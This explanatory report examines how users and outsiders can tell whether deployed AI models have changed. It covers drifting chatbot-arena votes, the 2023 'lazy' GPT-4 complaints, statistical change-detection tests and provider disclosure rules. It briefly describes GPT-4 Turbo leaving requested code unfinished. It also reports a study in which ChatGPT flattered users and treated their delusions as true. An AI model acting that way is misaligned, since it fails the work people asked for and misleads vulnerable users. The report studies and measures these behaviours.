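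The threshold model alone does not guarantee a stable ranking. If the votes that turned into rejections had mostly been wins for the weaker model, the stronger model's share of the remaining wins would have risen. The ranking was also less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and few models, and did not level off until December.

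A steady ranking rules out some explanations. If voters had become careless, the stronger model's share of votes would have moved towards 50%, and if one model in a pair had secretly got worse, the other model's share would have risen. But harder questions could make both models fail more often without changing their ranking, so Chen and colleagues had to test such causes separately.

### The rival explanations

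The table shows how fast "both are bad" rose in some of these tests. If another cause explained the whole rise, that rate would fall to about zero once the team adjusted for that cause.

| Possible cause | What the team compared | Rise, in points a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Harder prompts | Prompts of similar language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
| | Easy, single-question prompts in English | 1.30 |
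| Changes in how hosts ran the models | Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots only | 1.41 |
| | Models with a stable answer length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the website | Votes between one major change and the next | 2.61 |
| | Votes between any change and the next | 1.03 |
| Different voters | The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| | The same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |

The evidence is weakest on whether users' prompts became more demanding. The site's operators used a language model to tag the difficulty of every prompt by the same criteria, so the tags are comparable across the two years. But all the information in the log about prompts and conversations explains only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. The log doesn't include the text itself, so people could have been asking for more in ways that the tags missed.

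Chen and colleagues estimated how influential unrecorded features of the prompts would have to be to account for the trend. If a complete description of the prompts would explain only 2.6% of the variation, the unrecorded features would have to be 36 times as influential as the recorded ones. If it would explain 23%, they would only have to be equally influential. Nobody can tell from the log which assumption is closer to the truth. Looking only at prompts that recur often might have helped. The estimate for those prompts was similar, at 1.61, but it was based on so few votes that the true value could be zero.

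The data also do not show that the models were entirely unchanged. A host can run fixed weights with a new system prompt or a shorter limit on answers, and such changes usually affect how much a model writes. Only eight of the 40 models the team checked had a stable answer length. Answers from `gpt-4-0125-preview` became about 4% shorter each month, and those from Llama 3 70B about 6% longer. Changing prompts may account for some of this. The eight stable models still show a rise of 1.16 points a month, so changes in serving may have contributed to the trend but probably do not explain most of it.

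The website's history is easier to check because its code is public. Programmers changed the voting page 56 times during the period, and eleven of those changes were major. The shifts in "both are bad" votes at the major changes were no larger on average than those at comparison dates, and the two that were statistically significant were decreases.

Earlier research attributed falling product ratings to a change in who was rating, since early buyers tend to be enthusiasts. Arena's voters did change, but individual voters also became harsher over time. People who arrived later were harsher from the start. For each month later that they arrived, their first recorded vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad".

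Both findings depend on identifying voters by network address, which is imprecise. One "voter" may be several people in an office, and a regular voter who changes networks looks like a newcomer. This matters most for the first votes, because some apparent newcomers may have been voting for a year. The result for the same voter on the same pair is the most direct, but it is based on 11,642 votes, fewer than one in a hundred.

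### What moves the standard

Chen and colleagues draw on a theory that the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964. People judge a thing against an adaptation level, which is roughly a running average of similar things they have experienced. As AI models improve, users' adaptation level rises, and a model that stays the same falls further below it. This would explain why newcomers arrived with high standards, since they could have used better models elsewhere before their first vote.

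The theory implies that one more encounter with a strong model should make little difference, and the data fit this. The site chose at random which models a voter saw, within its own sampling weights, so the team could test whether people became harsher right after seeing a strong model, and found that they did not. New top models as a group did not produce a consistent jump either. The share rose when GPT-4o arrived but fell by 1.3 points when a new GPT-4 Turbo arrived a month earlier.

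The evidence for the mechanism is still indirect. The log does not record which other AI systems people had used. The average quality of models on the site rose in an almost straight line over the period, so anything else that grew steadily would fit the votes equally well.

One such possibility is that users get better at finding faults. During the argument over GPT-4 in July 2023, Willison thought it more likely that people were seeing more of the model's flaws now that the novelty had worn off (*Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, 2023). A user who has once caught a chatbot inventing a book will check the next title it recommends. That user finds more errors even though their standards have not changed, and a vote cannot distinguish higher standards from better error detection. An experiment could distinguish them by showing people answers with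 known flaws and recording both whether they spot the flaws and whether they accept the answers.

The log ends in August 2024, and Arena's voters are people who enjoy comparing AI models. The preprint therefore does not show how fast standards rise among ordinary users, or whether they are still rising in 2026. Users of a named product may also behave differently, because they know which product they are judging and can read other people's complaints about it.

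### Correcting for the drift with fixed references

If voters become harsher towards all models at about the same rate, a company can measure that rate on models it knows have not changed and subtract it. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 frozen models with many votes. Seventeen showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, so anyone who tracked the models one at a time would have concluded that 17 had got worse.

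For each model, the team then estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include that model, and subtracted it from the votes on pairs that did. This cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, but three models still showed a significant rise and one now showed a significant fall.

A company could do the same with its own ratings. Suppose users reject 15% of its assistant's answers in January and 23% in June, while the same users reject 20% and then 27% of the answers from an old snapshot that the company has kept running. The rejection rate rose eight points for the assistant and seven for the unchanged snapshot, so about one point could come from a change in the assistant.

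This correction works whether the shared rise comes from pickier users or harder questions, so it cannot show which is responsible. It would also hide a fault that affected both the assistant and the snapshot, such as an error in the routing they share. Showing people a fixed set of saved answers would be a stricter test, because neither the questions nor the answers could change.

A company may not want to remove the drift altogether. If people now need more from an assistant, a higher rejection rate fairly reflects how well it serves them, even if the assistant has not changed. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the raw and corrected figures.

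### The "lazy" GPT-4 of December 2023

In late 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. It gave shorter answers, left code unfinished, or explained how to do a task instead of doing it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote that his informal tests suggested the complaints might be true, according to CIO Dive. OpenAI replied in December that it had not updated the model since November 11 and that the laziness was not intentional. It then clarified that it did not mean the model had "somehow changed itself", Search Engine Roundtable reported. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, the company explained that differences in behaviour could be subtle and might affect only some prompts, so customers and employees could take a long time to notice them.

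A popular theory held that ChatGPT was doing less work because it was December. Its system prompt includes the date, and the model may have learned from its training text that people work less in that month. Rob Lynch, a product manager, tested this through the API. He sent GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 477 times with a system prompt dated May and 477 times with one dated December. In his summary, which Willison reproduced, the answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December. A t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages, gave a probability below 0.00000023 that chance alone would produce such a gap.

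Others could not confirm the result. Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the t-test was invalid because the lengths of the answers did not follow a bell curve. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that he found no significant difference with a more suitable test. Matei Zaharia, who worked on the 2023 comparison of GPT-4 versions, told CIO Dive that the difference was small and "could well just be due to chance".

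These objections are weaker than they look. With 477 answers in each group, a t-test usually works well enough even when the data do not follow a bell curve. A failed replication may also have been too small to detect the difference. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, a second-hand summary, describes one with 80 answers for each month and a p-value of 0.089, which is not significant. Lynch's figures imply that answer lengths had a standard deviation of about 630 characters, so a test with 80 answers per group would detect a true gap of 212 characters only about 56% of the time.

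A more serious problem is that Lynch compared only two system prompts on one task. Changing any word in a prompt can alter the answers, so a gap between "May" and "December" may have nothing to do with winter. Comparing May with June would have shown how much an irrelevant change of month alters the answers. Even if the effect were real, answers that are 5% shorter would not explain why a model left code unfinished.

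There was better evidence for the laziness itself. The makers of Aider, a programming tool, built a test of 89 tasks designed to get a model to replace code with a comment such as "add logic here". Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reports that the November snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo did so on 12 of them. In January, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a new version "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". On February 4, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy" (Fortune, 2024).

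Users had therefore noticed a real trait of GPT-4 Turbo. If they were comparing it with the GPT-4 they had used before November, they may also have been right that the product had changed. But the evidence does not support the claim that the model kept getting lazier through December, when, by OpenAI's account, it did not change. A fixed model that sometimes leaves work unfinished will produce runs of bad answers by chance, and someone who has just read about laziness will see each of them as a symptom.

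It was also hard to tell whether the January version of GPT-4 Turbo had fixed the laziness it was meant to cure. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* found that it scored worse than the November version in one code-editing format and better in another. Aider concluded that the January version seemed lazier overall.

### What false alarms do to true ones

Complaints about models that have not changed make complaints about real changes harder to believe. The effect is easy to calculate, although the numbers here are made up for illustration.

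Suppose that a real decline in a company's products begins in 50 out of 1,000 weeks, and that a wave of complaints follows in 40 of those 50. Chance, rising standards or a popular post also cause waves in 20% of the other 950 weeks, or 190. The company then sees 230 waves, of which only 40, or 17%, reflect a real decline. The table shows how this proportion depends on the rate of false waves.

| Weeks without a decline that still bring a wave of complaints | Waves that reflect a real decline |
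|---|---|
| 2% | 68% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 40% | 10% |

Users catch 80% of real declines in every row, and only the rate of false alarms differs. The strength of a wave of complaints as evidence depends on how much more likely it is with a decline than without one. In the 20% row it is four times as likely (80% against 20%), so a wave raises the odds of a real decline from 1:19 to 4:19.

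A company in that position would carry out nearly five fruitless investigations for every useful one. Each can occupy engineers for more than a week, so the company has good reason to wait to see whether a wave of complaints fades. But if it always waits a month, every real decline will last at least a month. Users' rising standards make this problem worse because they produce more false alarms just when models are improving fastest.

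Experienced observers discount complaints in the same way. In late August 2025, a faulty software rollout lowered the quality of some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison thought the case notable because complaints about declining quality are often unfounded. His scepticism was reasonable, but it would have led him to doubt accurate complaints in this case.

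### Which complaints carry information

The number of complaints is a poor guide to whether a model has changed. If a thousand people read the same forum thread, or try the same impressive rival, and then say that a model feels worse, their reports share a cause and are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent reports. Reports from people who have not heard about one another's experience are stronger evidence, so complaints from the first few days of a wave are more useful than those from the weeks after the press has covered it.

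A complaint is strong evidence of a fault if a model without one would rarely prompt it. Almost any model will sometimes seem "dumber", but in 2025 Claude put Thai characters into English answers, which a model that works properly hardly ever does. If a symptom is 200 times as likely with a fault as without one, a report of it raises the odds of a fault in the example from 1 to 19 to 200 to 19, a probability of 91%.

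Comparing complaints across products also helps show whether rising standards are the cause. On Arena, standards rose for nearly all models together. Rising standards are therefore an unlikely explanation if people complain about only one model, or only about that model on a single platform, while their opinion of its rivals stays the same. Complaints that begin on one day also suggest that an event set them off, although it may have been a news story or the launch of a better competitor rather than a change to the model.

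A complaint is most useful when it includes the exact prompt and answers from before and after the suspected change. Other people can then compare the answers instead of judging one on its own, and comparative judgements of this kind held steady on Arena in 2024. The prompt also helps engineers find faults like those OpenAI described, which may affect only some prompts. Engineers who don't know which prompts to try may miss them.

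## How can outsiders find out that the model behind a service has changed?

An outsider can save several answers to each of many prompts, send the same prompts again later, and test whether both sets of answers came from the same distribution. Researchers have made such tests cheap enough to run every hour. The tests show only that something changed, so to learn what changed, outsiders have to measure particular behaviours or rely on what the provider discloses.

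### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a comparison of two samples. The tester sends the same prompts on two occasions and calculates

D = W₁ + W₂ − 2B

where W₁ and W₂ are the average similarity of two answers from the same occasion, and B is the average similarity of an answer from the first occasion and one from the second. Gao and colleagues measure similarity by counting the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same token or character.

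Suppose a model answers a question with either "cat" or "dog". In March it chooses "cat" 60% of the time, and in June 40%. Two answers from the same month match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A March answer and a June answer match with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. D is the sum of the two same-month probabilities minus twice the cross-month probability, so here it is 0.52 + 0.52 − 0.96 = 0.08. For an unchanged model, D would average zero. To see whether chance could explain the measured value, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates D, many times over. If fewer than 5% of the recalculated values are as large as the original one, the tester reports a change.

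In simulations, Gao and colleagues altered open models by lowering the precision of their weights or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. It also usually detected brief extra training on computer code, even though the prompts only asked the model to continue Wikipedia paragraphs. A tester may therefore be able to detect a change without guessing which subject it affects most.

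The first sample can also come from a trusted copy of the model. In summer 2024, the team checked 31 commercial endpoints (each is one model as offered by one provider) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven produced a different distribution of outputs from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as GPT-4o, so they need answers that someone saved earlier. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial "shadow" APIs, adds that passing does not prove a service runs the model it claims to, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

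### Reading the probabilities

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper method. Some APIs return, with each token, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The method uses these numbers and ignores the answer itself:

1. The tester sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply.
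2. The tester records the log probabilities and repeats the request, for example ten times now and ten times next month.
3. For each token, the tester averages the log probability in each period and takes the difference, ignoring its sign.
4. The average of these differences over all tokens is the test score. Shuffling the readings between the two periods shows how large a score chance would produce.

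Suppose the probability of one token falls from 50% to 48%. An outsider who sees only the chosen tokens would need about 9,800 answers each from before and after the change to detect it reliably, by the formula for comparing two success rates. If the log probabilities are visible, the outsider can read the new value almost directly, with a little noise because server load slightly alters the model's calculations.

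Chauvin and colleagues compared methods by making 290 altered versions of five small open models, with alterations ranging from severe damage to a single step of extra training. The accuracy figure in the table is the probability that a test gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance. The costs assume one round of requests an hour at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What the tester sends | Accuracy (95% interval) | Cost per year |
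|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Exam accuracy | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts with 50-token answers | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so tracking may be no more accurate than the exam questions, but it costs less than a thousandth as much.

### Four months of hourly checks

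Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model, but the company hosting it still chooses the numerical precision, software and chips. OpenAI and xAI, which serve their own closed models, had one flagged change between them in 9.7 years of combined monitoring. The other eight providers had 36 in about 33 years.

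Nobody has confirmed most of these changes. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The total counts two changes twice because they appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model. Another change was probably a superficial one in how the service converted tokens to text.

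The alarm rule matters as much as the test. An hourly test with a false alarm rate of 1% would raise about 88 false alarms a year on every endpoint, so the team used a much stricter rule. They compared each set of 24 hourly readings with the previous 24, and raised an alarm only if the score was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean. A score of 1.0 means the probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7 from one day to the next.

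This rule favours large, abrupt changes. If log probabilities shifted steadily by 3.0 over 60 days, neighbouring days would differ by only 0.05, and the alarm would not go off even though the typical probability had changed twentyfold. The rule has the same weakness as a quality monitor with a rolling baseline, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM might improve it. The 37 alarms probably undercount the changes, because the method can detect far smaller changes than the rule allowed it to report.

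### Prompts with two equally likely answers

Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method that needs only the output tokens. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply.

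When two tokens are tied as the most likely reply to a prompt, a low temperature makes even a very small change in their probabilities detectable. Suppose an update makes one token 1% more likely than the other. At temperature 1, its share of the replies rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is almost impossible to detect. At temperature 0.001, the software raises the ratio of 1.01 to the power 1,000, and the token's share becomes 99.995%, so a prompt that used to produce two different answers almost always gives the same one. A prompt with a clear favourite would give the same answer before and after the update, so it wouldn't show the change.

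To find border inputs, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The team found at least one for 76% of 131 endpoints without paying for extra reasoning. The tester then collects 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline, and three to each at every later check. If two tokens tie exactly, an unchanged model will give the same answer to a prompt all three times in a quarter of checks. It would do so for all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000.

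The method reached an accuracy of 0.9 on altered versions of nine open models, with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that also used only the text of the answers cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. The team also checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day and found eight lasting changes in 23 days. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI, a hosting company, had redirected the name of an older Mistral model to an entirely different model.

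The trial compared the answers from every check with the original 50, so a series of small updates could not shift the baseline. Border inputs are useful because they are sensitive, but that sensitivity also makes them a poor measure of how much the model has changed. A trivial update can break a tie as completely as a new model does, and the tester then has to look for new border inputs.

### What an alarm leaves open

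None of these tests shows whether a model became worse. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy on programming problems differed. Some pairs were far apart but about equally accurate, often because both failed in different ways. A test that can detect one step of extra training will also detect many changes that no user would notice or mind. It also cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware.

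A model may have changed even if a monitor raises no alarm. A provider could shorten the model's answers without affecting the first token, and a monitor that checks only that token would miss the change. Faults that affect few requests are also easy to miss. When Anthropic's router misdirected 0.8% of requests in August 2025, a monitor that sent one request an hour would have had an 82% chance of missing the fault for a whole day.

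Providers can also make monitoring harder, intentionally or not. They could recognise the test prompts and treat them differently, although Chauvin and colleagues think that being caught doing so would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. This made one-token tests more expensive on OpenRouter.

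### Measuring the behaviour itself

Outsiders who want to know whether a model has become more flattering or less safe have to test for that, as Kaplan's instrument does for three safety traits. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another language model simulated the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. An AI judge counted helpful behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and harmful ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. It weighted each behaviour by its strength.

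Researchers tested `gpt-5-chat-latest` through the API in early October 2025 and compared the results with those from SpiralBench, a test that had used the same 14 opening prompts in August. The model had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, and by October that ratio had roughly reversed. The results for `chatgpt-4o-latest` were roughly the same on both dates, so a difference between the two test runs is a less likely explanation. `gpt-5-chat-latest` is an alias, which means OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing the name, and the company's October training on emotional distress may have contributed to the reversal. Fourteen conversations are too few to measure the change precisely, but a reversal this large can be detected without a precise estimate.

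The change was an improvement. A two-sample test would have raised the same alarm if October had been the worse month.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that behaviour through the API doesn't reliably match what people experience in ChatGPT. OpenAI offers these API models so that researchers can study the behaviour of the chat product. GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. It also referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. Research assistants had to copy every message by hand to test the website, which helps explain why most researchers use the API.

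In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions of American presidents and 15 possible reforms. He ran each prompt twice a day in fresh chats from September 13 to October 12, 2026, and used the difference between the two runs as a null test. He found three changes that the interface barely revealed, if at all.

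- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 as the limit of its knowledge instead of January. On those days its comments were 16% longer and it rated the reforms as less contested. In the middle of this period it gave January for one day, and its answers returned to normal for that day.
- Mistral's chatbot moved to a new system on September 27. Its comments on presidential actions grew from 31 to 90 characters, and its average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. The interface showed little more than a renamed option at first.
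- On five days shortly before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5 gave much more neutral scores. At high effort, the share of actions it rated as having no lasting effect rose from 0.3% to 8%. Neither its description of itself nor the length of its comments changed.

The evidence is strongest for Mistral, because its confidence was lower on every day after the switch than on any day before it. For Opus 5, Vasilyev picked out the unusual days after seeing the data, so he also compared all days before the release with all days after it, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly. But his tests treat the days as independent, and if a service stays in one state for several days, the results can look more certain than they are.

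The Mistral data also show how a sudden change can look like gradual drift. When Vasilyev plotted the average difference between answers against the number of days separating them, the line for Mistral rose steadily all month, because pairs of answers further apart in time were more likely to fall on opposite sides of the switch. A plot of the daily averages, however, showed one abrupt drop.

### What providers disclose

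Providers could answer many of these questions themselves. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which rates nine companies on what they disclose about changes after release. On average, the companies earned 44.4% of the possible points. OpenAI earned the most, 23 out of 37, and Meta the fewest, 8. The table shows some of the scorecard's items.

| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
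|---|---|
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents model names that always refer to one version | 5 |
| Permits independent benchmarking in its terms of service | 3 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 |
| Marks safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets an outsider match a served model to its published evaluation | 0 |

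OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives detailed scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but it does not specify whether they apply to `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, a snapshot that developers can request. Anthropic is the one company that names the snapshot it evaluated, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions.

The scorecard is based on public evidence, so a company with careful internal records can still score badly. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. The benchmarking item is open to interpretation, because most of the six companies that failed it do not ban benchmarking outright. Their terms place limits on using the service to build or support competing products, which could discourage independent tests.

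It is technically possible for companies to identify their models more precisely. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each version with a content hash, a code calculated from the version's files, and keeps old versions available. If the hash is the same, the files should be the same. Outsiders still have to trust that the company runs the version it names, but a two-sample test can help them check.

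### When should a provider have to announce a change?

Rules such as the European Union's AI Act refer to "substantial" changes without defining most of them. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Results on a benchmark or a fixed set of safety questions shift beyond a threshold, or a new dangerous capability appears | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
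| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, a classifier, routing or the reasoning budget | Record the change publicly within a fixed time |

The component trigger would have helped most with the cases at Anthropic in 2026. It would have made public the dates when Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort and added length limits in Claude Code, so users could have compared their work before and after. It would have helped less with the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, because a company can't disclose an effect it hasn't noticed. Anthropic could have announced only the change it intended.

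Like any monitor of slow change, the drift trigger needs a fixed baseline. Someone also has to choose the thresholds and decide which behaviours count. Abraham and Bucknall offer their criteria as illustrations and leave those choices open.

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist, because the rules would raise costs, expose companies to more audits and limit their freedom to adjust a product quickly. A company that makes five relevant changes a week would publish 260 entries a year, and few readers could tell which ones mattered. Companies might also tune their models to the official test questions while behaviour changed in areas the questions don't cover. Changing the questions regularly, or letting approved outsiders keep some secret, would reduce this risk but not remove it. It is also unclear who should report a change when another company has modified an open-weight model.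 They answer the general objection by noting that makers of aircraft and medicines already have to report changes and repeat tests.

They also propose legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, researchers would have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider. Without such protection, a company could meet every disclosure duty and still use its terms of service to stop others from checking.

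Businesses that build on these models can partly protect themselves without new rules. Chishti and colleagues recommend that a business write down what its application requires, such as correctly formatted output every time, test each kind of risk separately and adopt an update only if it passes. This works when the business uses a snapshot and decides when to move to the next one. If it uses an alias, or the provider changes something around the snapshot, the new behaviour reaches customers before the business can test and reject it.
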